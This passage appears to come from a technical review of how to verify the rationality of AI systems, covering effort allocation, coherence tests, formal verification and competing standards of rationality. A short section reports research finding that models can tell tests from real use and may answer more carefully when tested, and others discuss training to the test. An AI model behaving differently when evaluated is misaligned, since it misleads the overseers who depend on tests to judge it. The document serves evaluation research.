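| Correlation of effort with difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
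| Correlation of effort with points | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Coverage, open models | 80% | 61% | 40% |

The models mostly worked through the problems in order until the budget ran out. This is as good as any other plan if all the problems are worth the same and the model cannot tell which are easy. Low coverage can also be sensible, because solving 8 problems is better than starting 20 and finishing none.

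The near-zero correlation with points is harder to defend. In the exams behind these figures, Fan and colleagues assigned each problem between 1 and 15 points at random, so its points were unrelated to its difficulty. To maximize its score, a model should have put more effort into the problems worth more points, especially in the longest exams.

In another version, the easiest problems were worth the most. The two DeepSeek-V4 models did well by working in order when these problems came first. When the hardest problems came first, these two models still tended to work in order, and their scores fell by 16 to 19 percentage points. Most of the open models lost little or nothing from this change.

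The models also used tokens on problems they were unlikely to solve. In ten-problem exams with random point values, on average 32% of the reasoning went to problems that the same model had failed when it had up to 40,960 tokens for that problem alone. The model could not have predicted these failures with certainty, so some of this use was unavoidable.

Fan and colleagues then compared how the models did when they divided the budget themselves with a simple baseline, which divides the budget equally and gives the model each problem separately. With five problems, the models scored 2.6 percentage points higher on average when they divided the budget themselves. With ten, the results were nearly equal. With 20, all seven models did worse than with the equal split, by 5.0 points on average.

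The equal split is a program that the same machine could run with the same total budget for reasoning. If the result holds up, it refutes the claim that these models make the best use of their budget in long exams. Part of the advantage may come from seeing one problem at a time, which prevents the problems from interfering with each other. This matters if the verifier wants to know whether the model itself allocates effort badly, but not if the verifier is evaluating a whole product, whose developer could add a few lines of code to separate the problems.

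Telling the models to plan how to divide their effort raised the open models' coverage of the longest exams from 40% to 54%, but did not make them favour valuable problems. In exams based on short computer programs, four of the models showed the same general pattern, with a correlation of about 0.02 between effort and points. Fan and colleagues did not test any models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the results may not apply to the strongest current systems.

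### Training models to count the cost

Developers can include the cost of reasoning in training. Oh and Gobet describe a method that De Sabbata and colleagues introduced in 2024, called rational metareasoning. For each piece of reasoning, the model receives the reward

log(probability of the correct answer with the reasoning) − log(probability without it) − γ × number of tokens,

where γ is the price of a token. Suppose γ is 0.001 and the reasoning takes 500 tokens, so it costs 0.5. If it raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is 1.39 and the reward is 0.89. If it raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.99, the gain is only 0.10 and the reward is −0.40, so training discourages it.

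Oh and Gobet report that models trained this way learned to reason briefly about easy problems and at length about hard ones. This shows that training can make a model adjust its effort according to how much the effort helps, but not that the resulting allocation is the best possible.

The reward may also differ from what users want. Because of the logarithm, raising the probability of a correct answer from 0.01 to 0.10 increases the reward by 2.30, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 increases it by only 0.59. A user who cares about the number of correct answers would much prefer the second improvement. A verifier should therefore test such a model using the user's own values and prices rather than the training reward.

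This reward also treats each problem separately, so it doesn't directly teach a model to give up on one problem to save tokens for another. Fan and colleagues mention a newer method, ROI-Reasoning, that trains models to solve or skip problems under a shared token limit, although the model must still take them in a fixed order.

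## What does a passed test leave unproven?

A system that passes a test of coherence, choice or accuracy has given acceptable answers to the questions the tester asked. It may still fail on other questions, or on the same questions worded differently. Its developers may also have trained it to pass the test without making it more rational in use. These problems affect every standard.

### Inputs nobody tried

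A random sample with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate, as in the earlier example of 300 sets of questions. At 95% confidence, the limit after n tests is about 3 ÷ n. With 3,000 groups of related questions, the limit is about 0.1%, because a system that failed on 0.1% of the pool would have a 5% chance (0.999^3,000) of passing every test.

That limit may be too high for some uses. A service that answers a million such groups a day could still give incoherent answers to up to 1,000 of them. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take 3 million tests without a failure.

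The limit also applies only to questions drawn the same way as the test questions, so it doesn't cover questions chosen by an adversary. Suppose a model becomes incoherent whenever the prompt contains one particular ten-digit number. Random ten-digit numbers would trigger the fault about once in 10 billion prompts, so sampling would almost certainly miss it, but anyone who knows the number can trigger it every time. A bookmaker's customers also look for mispriced bets rather than betting at random. An automated search for failures imitates them better than random sampling does, but if the search finds nothing, the verifier can't infer a failure rate from that result.

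### Trying every input

Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computer science, establishes that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, such as the three-city weather program. It also depends on including programs that can use unlimited memory and run forever. A language model with a fixed limit on the length of its prompts and answers always stops, so a computer could in principle run it on every prompt and check the results.

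In practice, there are far too many prompts to test them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^100 = 10^500 different prompts of 100 tokens. A computer that tried a billion billion prompts a second would need about 10^482 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. Checking coherence is an even larger task, because it requires comparing answers to at least two prompts, and there are about 10^1,000 pairs.

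### Proofs about neural networks

A formal proof can cover a whole range of inputs without running the network on each one. In a common method, bound propagation, the verifier starts with the range of possible inputs and calculates the range of values each neuron could produce, layer by layer, through to the output.

Suppose a tiny network takes a number x between −1 and 1. One neuron outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. A second neuron does the same for −x, and the network adds the two outputs. The result is the absolute value of x, so it is never above 1. But each neuron can output anything from 0 to 1, and simple bound propagation doesn't account for the fact that the two are never active together, so it shows only that the result is at most 2.

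The verifier can fix this by splitting the problem into two cases. If x is positive, the second neuron outputs 0, and if x is negative, the first one does. The result is at most 1 in both cases, which completes the proof. But every neuron that could be either active or inactive may double the number of cases, so fifty such neurons could require more than 10^15. Good tools use tighter bounds to avoid most of the splitting, but this isn't always possible.

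Researchers have compared these tools in an annual competition since 2020. A tool scores nothing for a task it doesn't finish within the time limit. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

The networks in the previous year's competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are especially difficult to verify because they combine more kinds of nonlinear operation. The two image-classifying transformers in one set of tasks had 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. For each image, a tool had 100 seconds to prove that the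 classification would stay correct if every colour value changed by at most 1/255. A language model with 8 billion parameters is about 100,000 times as large as these transformers.

Many of these tasks concern small changes to a single input, whereas coherence depends on how answers to different inputs fit together. To prove that a network's credences in a claim and its negation always add up to 1, the verifier has to reason about two runs of the network. The competition's original specification language could not express this kind of property. Its developers released a new version in 2026 to fix this and other problems, which makes such requirements easier to write down but not easier to prove.

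Rounding is a further difficulty, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic while computers round at every step. Ladner and colleagues explain that an input very close to the boundary of a property may or may not violate it, depending on the details of how the network runs. A verifier should therefore try to prove that incoherence stays below a small tolerance, rather than that it is exactly zero.

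For large language models, researchers have mostly settled for narrower guarantees. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) lists guarantees about filters around a model, distributions of prompts, and records of what the model did. None of these covers the worst-case behaviour of the network itself.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates guaranteed bounds on the probability that a language model's response to one prompt has a given property. The program explores possible responses token by token, starting with the most probable. A verifier could use it to bound the probability that a model answers a question with a credence between 0.6 and 0.8. If the complete answers explored so far have a total probability of 0.70 inside that range and 0.10 outside it, the probability must lie between 0.70 and 0.90. Exploring more answers narrows the bounds.

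Wadhwa and colleagues tested the method on five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, looking for privacy leaks, insecure code and toxic text. With the same budget, it proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling method did. But the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. For models that reason before answering, they sampled the reasoning and calculated bounds only for the answer that followed. Each guarantee also covers only one prompt, so to make claims about many prompts they drew a random sample of them, which again produces a statistical bound.

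### Whose answers does the test record?

A coherence check treats all the answers as coming from one agent. The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that a system that only predicts the next word can never be ideally rational, because the probability that a text will make a claim is different from the probability that the claim is true, and the most likely description of an action may not describe the best action. He concludes that such systems are bound to be exploitable, with credences that allow Dutch books and preferences that allow money pumps.

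This seems too strong as a claim about every possible next-word predictor. If the three-city weather program wrote all the text that a system learned to predict, a perfect predictor would give the same coherent answers as the program. Whether a predictor is exploitable therefore depends partly on the text it predicts. Developers can also train a model further after it has learned to predict text, or add software that corrects its probabilities before anyone sees them. But neither point shows that a particular model is safe from exploitation, and most real text comes from people who disagree with each other.

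Dragonevskiy proves a more limited result about such text. Suppose a system learns from two authors who write equally often. Anna always says that coffee is good for the heart, and Ben always says that it isn't. Anna writes formally 80% of the time and casually 20%, while Ben does the reverse. If a formal text discusses coffee and the heart, the probability that Anna wrote it is 0.8, so a perfect predictor gives a probability of 0.8 to the claim that coffee is good for the heart. In a casual text, it gives that claim a probability of 0.2.

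If people treat these probabilities as the system's credences, a bettor can buy a ticket on the claim in a casual conversation for €0.20 and sell one in a formal conversation for €0.80. The payouts cancel, so the bettor keeps €0.60 whether or not coffee is good for the heart. That is an arbitrage profit of 0.3 per unit staked. The system is coherent within each style, since it gives the negation 0.2 in formal texts and 0.8 in casual ones. A larger model or more text of the same kind would not remove the gap, because 0.8 and 0.2 are the correct predictions.

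One objection is that the system has done nothing wrong, because style is evidence about who is writing in the text it learned from, and ignoring that evidence would make its predictions worse. Dragonevskiy accepts this but replies that when people ask the system questions, they choose their own style, and their choice is no evidence about coffee. The two prices should therefore match whenever the developer has declared the two phrasings equivalent. This is a good reply if users want to know about coffee, but a system whose job is to imitate different authors should give the two phrasings different prices.

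The theorem covers only pure next-word prediction, so it doesn't show that a chatbot with further training must have the fault. Dragonevskiy's measurements suggest that some do. Qwen2.5 7B judged claims in two formats, yes or no in Russian and true or false in English, and for 13% of the claims its two probabilities differed by at least 0.5. Its answers were consistent about capital cities but often inconsistent about which of two mountains was higher or two rivers longer. He noticed this pattern only after his planned analysis, which makes it weaker evidence than a prediction would have been.

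The tester can also misread the answers. In one of these experiments, the software could not distinguish the label of an answer option from the start of the Russian word for "true", which reversed the recorded answers. A filter for invalid answers missed the error, and Dragonevskiy found it only because the credences differed so much between formats. A verifier should therefore read some raw answers before concluding that a model is irrational.

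### Fixing a role

Andrews recommends keeping the model in one role, which gives the verifier a way to decide which answers should be coherent with each other. In one of Andrews's examples, the prompt tells the model that it is a forecaster assessing weather probabilities. The model's answers to all the questions asked under that prompt should be coherent, but they don't have to agree with what it says when it plays a character in a story.

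Within a role, a model still fails if its answers change with the wording. Andrews suggests writing the formal problem first, describing it in several ways, and checking the answers together. A model would fail, for example, if it gave rain a credence of 0.7 under one description and 0.6 under another.

The verifier must decide what counts as a separate role. The system in the coffee example fails if Anna's formal style and Ben's casual style belong to the same role, but passes in both if they are separate roles. A verifier who treated every prompt as a new role could excuse any inconsistency between prompts, just as they could excuse any choice by describing the outcomes in enough detail. Before seeing any results, the verifier should therefore list the differences that are not supposed to matter, such as language, answer format and politeness.

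A pass also applies only to the role the model was given in the test, and a different role can change the result. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which models violated GARP considerably more often when given specialist roles, such as biotechnology expert. A company that wants a model as a purchasing assistant should test it with the instructions it will have in that job. The test should also include the kinds of remarks real users add, since even irrelevant personal notes made one model much less coherent in Andrews and Sarkar's experiments.

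### Training a model to be coherent

If developers train a model on a coherence check, its later passes on that check are harder to interpret. Training that rewards only coherence could also produce a useless model, since a model that always answers 0.5 passes many coherence checks.

Dragonevskiy tested this in September 2026 with Qwen2.5 1.5B, a very small language model. One group of models trained only on true and false statements of fact. Another also received a penalty equal to the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim in two formats. A second experiment added a calibration term, which penalised the squared difference between the model's credence and the truth for claims whose truth was known.

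| Training | Median incoherence on negation | Accuracy on facts | Accuracy on chains of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 55% | 72% |
| Facts only, first experiment | 0.331 | 86% | 95% |
| Facts and betting penalty | 0.003 | 79% | 70% |
| Facts only, second experiment | 0.282 | 83% | 94% |
| Facts, betting penalty and calibration | 0.0015 | 85% | 91% |

In the first experiment, the betting penalty reduced incoherence on new claims by a factor of about 100 compared with training on facts alone. But two of the four runs collapsed, and their accuracy on chains of comparisons (if A is larger than B and B is larger than C, is A larger than C?) fell to chance. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse, and a coherence check alone would have passed both. In one, every credence was 0.5, and in the other, the credences were extreme and consistent with each other but had little to do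 with the truth.

With the calibration term, eight of ten runs stayed stable, exactly the threshold he had set for success. The calibration term may not fully explain this result, because the second experiment also saved the model at regular intervals and kept the version that scored best on a combined test of coherence and accuracy. He had also weakened the betting penalty, although four runs at the original strength did well too.

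The betting penalty was still needed alongside calibration. In a later comparison, calibration without the penalty cut median incoherence on negation from 0.282 to 0.118, but did not reduce the profit from asking in two formats. With both calibration and the penalty, that profit fell from 0.116 to 0.041.

The results need caution because the preprint has a single author and no peer review, and the success criteria were in Dragonevskiy's own files instead of a public registry. The models were also small, and the questions came from templates. The method worked on Phi-3.5, a model from another family, but one of four runs with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed. Changing the penalty strength prevented this in four further runs, too few to show that the problem is solved. The warning about collapse is better supported than the exact figures, because anyone can verify that constant answers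 of 0.5 pass these checks.

### Coherence as a by-product

Developers can also train a model on real outcomes and see whether its coherence improves. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3 8B on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles, such as who would become the next prime minister of Ukraine, plus 2,000 yes-or-no questions. On the news questions, the training rewarded correct answers and credences that matched the model's chances of being right. None of the training rewarded coherence.

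They then ran Paleka and colleagues' ten checks on questions about events up to 2028. Average incoherence fell on nine checks but rose by 46% on the one that compares a claim with its negation. The paper's main text reports an overall improvement of 44%, while its detailed results show one of 15%, from 0.031 to 0.026. The detailed figures are more reliable because they match the averages of the ten individual scores.

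The 15% reduction is much smaller than the one Dragonevskiy's penalty achieved, though the models and measures differ. It is harder to dismiss as training to the test, however, because the developers never trained on the checks. The increase on negation shows that accuracy training doesn't guarantee coherence, even on one of the simplest checks.

Outcome training can produce uninformative answers too. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded only the quality of the credences, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding a reward for correct answers reduced this to about 4%. Rewarding only correct answers made the credences worse than if the model had given every answer a credence of zero. These results show that a developer can improve one measure while making the model less useful, so a verifier should check several measures.

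### Models that recognise tests

A model can also pass because it behaves differently during tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human baseline was 0.92. The models are now more than a year old, and the study did not measure whether recognising a test changed their answers.

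Coherence tests may be particularly easy for a model to recognise, because few users ask for the probability of 14 related events in a row. Even without any intention to deceive, a model may have learned in training that questions of this form require careful arithmetic, and may answer ordinary questions less carefully.

A verifier can make tests harder for a model to recognise by taking real requests from a product's records, adding one test question to each, and running each in a separate session. Comparing the results with those from an obvious test gives some evidence about whether recognising a test changes the model's answers. If the model is much more coherent in the obvious test, that test overstates its coherence in ordinary use. If the results are the same, the model may still have recognised both as tests.

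### Held-out checks

The usual defence against training to the test is to keep some checks hidden from developers. A model can pass these only if it has learned something more general than how to pass the checks used in training. The more the hidden checks differ from the training checks, the more general that learning must be.

- New claims with familiar wording show that the model hasn't just memorised answers. Dragonevskiy's main test was of this kind, since the claims were new but came from the same templates.
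- New wording is a harder test. With a Russian phrase for negation that it had not seen in training, Phi-3.5's median incoherence was 0.0052, compared with 0.126 after training on facts alone. With the familiar phrase, it was practically zero, so a small part of the improvement depended on the wording.
- New logical relations are harder still. In Dragonevskiy's second experiment, training on negation and on different formats also made comparisons between three things more coherent. In the first, it had no clear effect on claims joined by "and". Correcting a model's forecasts on one check did not reliably improve the others in Paleka and colleagues' experiments either.

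A held-out set can become less reliable when developers use it repeatedly. Suppose they test 20 versions of a model, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one version passes, even if none is better than the others. If the developers release that version, they have in effect trained on the held-out set. Chandak and colleagues reduced this risk for their main accuracy test by not measuring performance on it until they had finished developing the model. They also took its questions from news outlets and months that they had not used in training.

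An outside verifier can write new checks for each version and keep them private, but must eventually send the questions to the model. If the developer runs the model on its own servers and keeps the logs, it may train the next version on those questions. Held-out checks also test only the kinds of inconsistency that the verifier thought of, and a pass gives a failure rate only for questions drawn in the same way. Andrews suggests using a second model to write new problems based on where the first did badly. This could uncover faults that a person would miss, but finding none would not prove that none exist.

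## How does the choice of standard change which systems pass?

The same answers can pass one standard of rationality and fail another. Three imaginary weather forecasters show how this happens.

### Three forecasters

Suppose frost occurs on 30% of winter nights in a valley. Three systems output credences in frost and no frost every evening, and nothing they can observe distinguishes one night from the next. The best credences are then 0.30 in frost and 0.70 in no frost.

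| Forecaster | Frost | No frost | Computation | Arbitrage profit | Expected Brier score, both questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sloppy | 0.30 | 0.65 | 1 unit | 0.025 | 0.4225 |
| Overconfident | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 unit | 0 | 1.14 |
| Expensive | 0.30 | 0.70 | 10 units | 0 | 0.42 |

Only the sloppy forecaster fails a coherence check. Its credences add up to 0.95, so a bettor can buy half a ticket on each claim for a total of €0.475 and collect €0.50 whatever the weather.

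Only the overconfident forecaster fails a reasonable test of accuracy. A system that answered 0.5 to both questions would have a Brier score of 0.50, where lower is better. The sloppy and expensive forecasters both beat that, and the overconfident one does far worse. The sloppy forecaster's mistake about "no frost" makes its score worse than the expensive forecaster's by just 0.05² = 0.0025.

Under resource rationality, the choice between the sloppy and expensive forecasters depends on the price of computation. Suppose a user would pay €1 to lower the Brier score by 0.01. The expensive forecaster's advantage is then worth €0.25 a night. If its nine extra units of computation cost more than that, the sloppy forecaster is the better choice, even though a bettor can exploit it.

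### Which rival programs count?

The sloppy forecaster's advantage disappears if the developer may add a line of code that divides both credences by their sum. The credences become about 0.316 and 0.684, with an expected score of about 0.4205. The division costs almost nothing, so the repaired program beats the original at any realistic price of computation. It also beats the expensive forecaster once that forecaster's extra computation costs more than €0.05 a night, equivalent to 0.0005 on the Brier scale.

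Another program could query the sloppy forecaster only about frost and subtract the answer from 1. This gives 0.30 for frost and 0.70 for no frost, the same answers as the compute-intensive forecaster, with a tenth of the computation. But if the developer kept the answer about "no frost" instead, the credences would be 0.35 and 0.65, and the score would rise to 0.425. The developer would need data to choose between the two, and a difference of 0.05 in frequency reaches two standard errors only after about 340 nights, or almost four winters.

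A verifier who compares a short list of programs can leave these repairs off the list. Bounded optimality compares a program with every program its machine could run, so the sloppy forecaster fails this standard if its machine can do a subtraction.

The compute-heavy forecaster also fails, because a program that always prints 0.30 and 0.70 gets the same score with no computation. To exclude such a program, the verifier has to include other environments. In a valley with frost on 60% of nights, that program would score 0.66, worse than answering 0.5 to everything.

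### How close to coherence is close enough?

A system is nearly coherent if its arbitrage profit is below some tolerance. None of its credences then needs to change by more than that tolerance to make the system coherent. The sloppy forecaster passes at a tolerance of 0.03 and fails at 0.02.

One way to set the tolerance is by how much arbitrage profit rounding can produce. If a system states its credences to two decimal places, that profit is at most 0.005. The arbitrage profit available against the sloppy forecaster is five times that, so rounding can't explain it.

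A particular test may allow some incoherence. The sloppy forecaster is incoherent by de Finetti's theorem, but it scores about 0.003 on Paleka and colleagues' measure, well below their threshold of 0.01, so it is consistent enough for their benchmark.

The verifier can better justify its choice of limit by considering the consequences of a failure. Suppose a bookmaker uses the sloppy forecaster's odds. With a fee of €0.03 a ticket, a bettor who buys one ticket on each claim pays €1.01 to receive €1, so the incoherence does no harm. Without the fee, the bettor makes €0.05 a night, or €50 over 1,000 nights. The profit per unit staked over the 1,000 nights is still 0.025, because the stakes grow too, so a bookmaker should also limit the total loss.

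### Does moving towards coherence help?

Any incoherent forecast has a coherent rival that scores better in every possible outcome, as Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove. No coherent forecast has such a rival. For the Brier score, the proof uses the same geometry as de Finetti's theorem, in which the coherent forecasts fill a shape whose corners are the possible outcomes:

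1. The Brier score in an outcome is the squared distance from the forecast's point to that outcome's point.
2. Move the forecast to the nearest coherent point. The shape has no dents, so the line back to the old forecast makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with the line to any outcome.
3. In a triangle with such an angle, the side opposite it is the longest. The old forecast was therefore further from every outcome than the new one is. The squared distance falls by at least the square of the distance moved.

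The nearest coherent forecast to the sloppy one adds 0.025 to each credence. The table compares this change with the other repairs.

| Repair | Frost, no frost | Score if frost | Score if no frost | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30, 0.65 | 0.9125 | 0.2125 | 0.4225 |
| Nearest coherent forecast | 0.325, 0.675 | 0.9113 | 0.2113 | 0.4213 |
| Divide by the sum | 0.316, 0.684 | 0.9363 | 0.1994 | 0.4205 |
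| Keep the answer on frost | 0.30, 0.70 | 0.9800 | 0.1800 | 0.4200 |
| Keep the answer on no frost | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.8450 | 0.2450 | 0.4250 |

Only moving to the nearest coherent forecast improves the score in both outcomes. Dividing the credences by their sum does better on average in this valley, but makes the score worse on frosty nights. Predd and colleagues' guarantee therefore doesn't apply to every method of making credences add up to 1.

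The guarantee holds for any continuous proper scoring rule (one that rewards honest reports) that adds up the scores for separate claims. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, shows that a condition weaker than continuity is enough. However, which replacement counts as "nearest" depends on the rule. Under a logarithmic score, the nearest replacement for the sloppy forecast is about 0.3245 and 0.6755 instead of 0.325 and 0.675.

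A system that can't become fully coherent can still benefit from getting closer. *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (De Bona and Staffel, 2017) shows that certain ways of reducing incoherence always improve accuracy, for suitable measures of both. If the sloppy forecaster moves halfway to the nearest coherent forecast, its credences become 0.3125 and 0.6625. The arbitrage profit available against it halves, and it gets three quarters of the Brier score improvement that moving all the way would guarantee.

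But De Bona and Staffel's result covers only some ways of becoming coherent. The sloppy forecaster could also become coherent by copying the overconfident one, which would nearly triple its Brier score. So a verifier can't conclude that the less incoherent of two systems is more accurate.

### When the nearest coherent forecast is a bad choice

Information about the world can favour a repair other than the nearest coherent credences. Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* gives the example of Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads but has credence 0.2 in both heads and tails. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5, which would improve his Brier score whichever way the coin lands. But given what he knows about the coin, the obvious repair is to keep 0.2 for heads and raise tails to 0.8.

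The nearest forecast can also make Joshua's decisions worse. Suppose one option pays 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails, and another loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. With his credence of 0.2 in heads, he picks the second option, which is worth 4.6 on average. With a credence of 0.5, he would pick the first, which is worth only 3.8 on average if the probability of heads is 0.2. Konek concludes that how much a bettor can win from someone is a poor measure of how well that person's credences guide action.

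The same thing can happen in the frosty valley. Suppose covering a crop costs a farmer €32 and frost on an uncovered crop costs €100. With the sloppy forecaster's credence of 0.30 in frost, the farmer leaves the crop uncovered and loses €30 on average. With the repaired credence of 0.325, the farmer covers it and pays €32.

Konek argues that if the measures of accuracy and of practical value are similar enough, some way of approaching coherence is guaranteed to improve both. A verifier should therefore use the nearest coherent forecast as a default and replace it when outcome data support a different one.

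Babic's *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* raises a different problem, that luck can reverse a ranking by incoherence. Suppose a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time. System X gives these two possibilities credences of 0.60 and 0.50, and system Y gives them 0.50 and 0.62. The credences sum to 1.10 for X and 1.12 for Y, so X is slightly closer to the coherent total of 1.

Both systems then see one toss. Each multiplies its credence in the possibility that favours the result by 1.6 and its credence in the other by 0.4, without rescaling the total to 1. If the coin lands heads, the totals become 1.16 for X and about 1.05 for Y. If it lands tails, they become 1.04 for X and about 1.19 for Y. Both systems updated in the same way, so it seems odd to call X the more rational one only if the coin lands tails.

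A system that rescales its credences at every update would avoid this problem, but Babic excludes rescaling because it would erase the incoherence he wants to study. A verifier who ranks systems by incoherence should therefore repeat the test after the systems have seen new evidence. Babic does accept the other defence of approximate coherence, that it limits how much a system can lose to bettors.

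### Choosers

Standards for choices can disagree in the same way. A charity's adviser may have incomplete preferences, like the system that had no preference between a clinic and a school. The adviser can fail a consistency test without losing anything it values. But if the charity measures success by the number of people helped, the adviser may do badly, because it has no preference for the project that helps more people.

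An ambiguity-averse system can produce the same numbers as the sloppy forecaster. Suppose it puts the chance of frost somewhere between 0.30 and 0.35 and evaluates every bet by its worst case. It will pay up to €0.30 for a ticket that pays €1 if there is frost, and up to €0.65 for one that pays €1 if there isn't. A tester who took these prices as credences would find a Dutch book.

The Dutch book fails in practice because the system charges more when it sells. It sells the frost ticket for no less than €0.35 and the other for no less than €0.70, so a bettor would pay at least €1.05 for a certain €1. In such cases, according to a 1991 result by Peter Walley that Dragonevskiy restates, price ranges avoid a sure loss exactly when at least one coherent set of credences fits inside them. A tester should therefore ask for buying and selling prices separately.

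This caution would make the system turn down some bets that are profitable on average, such as a no-frost ticket priced at €0.68 and worth €0.70 on average. But as long as the true frequency lies within its range, the system never accepts a bet that loses money on average. Elga and Gustafsson's money pump could still exploit it over a series of offers, unless it keeps to a plan.

Sometimes a less consistent rule leads to better choices. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* compares two ways to choose between automatic cars. A strict buyer takes the cheaper car and considers safety only if the prices are equal. A flexible buyer ignores price differences under $1,000 and safety differences of up to one star.

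| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

The flexible buyer prefers A to B and B to C because they are safer, but prefers C to A because it is more than $1,000 cheaper. These preferences form a cycle, while the strict buyer's are always transitive. Yet if each safety star is worth $1,000 to the owner, the flexible buyer makes the better choice in two of the three comparisons and the strict buyer in none. The flexible buyer loses $600 on average and the strict buyer loses $1,200.

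The paper argues that people and other limited agents often face this tradeoff, partly because no simple method works everywhere. An agent therefore does better with several methods, which may contradict each other. An AI product that sends some questions to a small model and others to a large one could have the same problem. In the car example, however, a program could subtract each price from the value of the stars and make all three choices correctly, without a cycle. The tradeoff exists there only if such a program isn't available.

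### Consistency with a harmful goal

A system can pass every consistency test while doing what its users least want. For example, an ambulance dispatcher that maximises revenue would always send the ambulance to an insured patient with a minor injury rather than to an uninsured patient who is dying. Its choices fit a utility function, and nobody can money-pump it. It could also have accurate credences and use very little computation.

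Making such a system more consistent could do harm. If random errors lead it to send the ambulance to the dying patient in 10 cases out of 100, removing those errors would leave those 10 patients without an ambulance. Andrews proposes using consistency tests in addition to other evaluations.

The verifier could add a utility function to the test, but would then have to decide which goals are good. Pothos and Pleskac (2022), in *Rethinking Rationality*, use the ultimatum game to show how difficult that can be. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A player who cares only about money should accept any positive amount. Chimpanzees sometimes do this, while people sometimes give weight to fairness.

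If the verifier defines utility as money, a system that rejects an offer of €1 out of €10 fails. If utility also includes fairness, the same rejection can be the best choice. A consistency test would pass both a greedy system and a fair one, as long as each chose consistently.

### The verdicts side by side

In the table, "good results" means doing well on a goal the verifier has stated, such as a low Brier score or patient survival.

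| System | Consistent credences or choices? | Good results? | Good use of computation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sloppy forecaster | No | Yes | Only if nobody may repair its answers and extra computation is expensive |
| Overconfident forecaster | Yes | No | No, because answering 0.5 is cheaper and better |
| Expensive forecaster | Yes | Yes | Only if extra computation is cheap and no cheaper program matches it |
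| Adviser with incomplete preferences | Can fail the test | Yes, if either project serves the goal | Yes, if comparing the projects further isn't worth the cost |
| Ambiguity-averse system | No, under expected utility | Mostly, but it misses some good bets | Yes, if a narrower range would cost more than the missed bets |
| Flexible car buyer | No | Better than the strict buyer | No, if it could value the stars in dollars |
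| Revenue-maximising dispatcher | Yes | No, for patients | No, for patients |

Pothos and Pleskac would like theories that require consistency to converge with theories based on how well an agent achieves its goals. The table shows that a system can pass either kind of standard and fail the other.

The standards may disagree less sharply about real systems than about these invented ones. In Andrews and Sarkar's experiments, more coherent language models also tended to forecast more accurately. But a 7-billion-parameter model that Dragonevskiy trained was overconfident even though its incoherence was close to zero. Its confidence was close to the maximum on most claims.

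The standards also differ in what a verifier has to supply, how hard they are to check, and what a pass means.

| Standard | Needed from outside the system | Cost of checking | What a pass implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Logical relations among the claims | Low for a few claims, potentially enormous for many | Nobody can make a Dutch book from these answers |
| Bayesian updating | Possible new evidence to show the system | Many repeated queries for small errors | The tested updates show no detectable violation |
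| Expected-utility consistency | Options, prices and a description of outcomes | Low for a finite set of choices | Some utility function, possibly a harmful one, fits these choices |
| Ecological rationality | True outcomes, a goal, an environment and rival methods | Little computation, but outcomes may take years | The system did at least as well as these rivals in this environment |
| Resource rationality | A goal, a price for computation and a list of rivals | Running every rival on the same cases | No listed rival gave better value |
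| Bounded optimality | A goal, a class of environments and a model of the machine | Usually prohibitive without a mathematical proof | No program could do better on this machine |

### What is the verification for?

Consistency makes it easier to predict a system from its past choices. Someone who knows the overconfident forecaster's credence in frost can calculate its credence in no frost exactly, but the same calculation is off by 0.05 for the sloppy forecaster. The revenue-maximising dispatcher is also easy to predict once an observer has worked out what it values. The flexible car buyer is harder to predict, because its choices of A over B and B over C would mislead an observer into expecting A over C. An observer who knew the buyer's rule would not make this mistake, so consistency matters most when only the choices are visible.

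Preventing exploitation calls for coherence checks and money-pump trials, but they may not be enough. A bettor who knows nothing about the weather can make a guaranteed profit from the sloppy forecaster but not from the overconfident one. A bettor who knows how often frost occurs can expect to make more from the overconfident forecaster, which sells no-frost tickets for €0.10 when they are worth €0.70 on average. The expected profit is €0.60 a ticket, compared with at most €0.05 from the sloppy forecaster. A company whose system trades with well-informed people therefore also needs evidence that the system is accurate.

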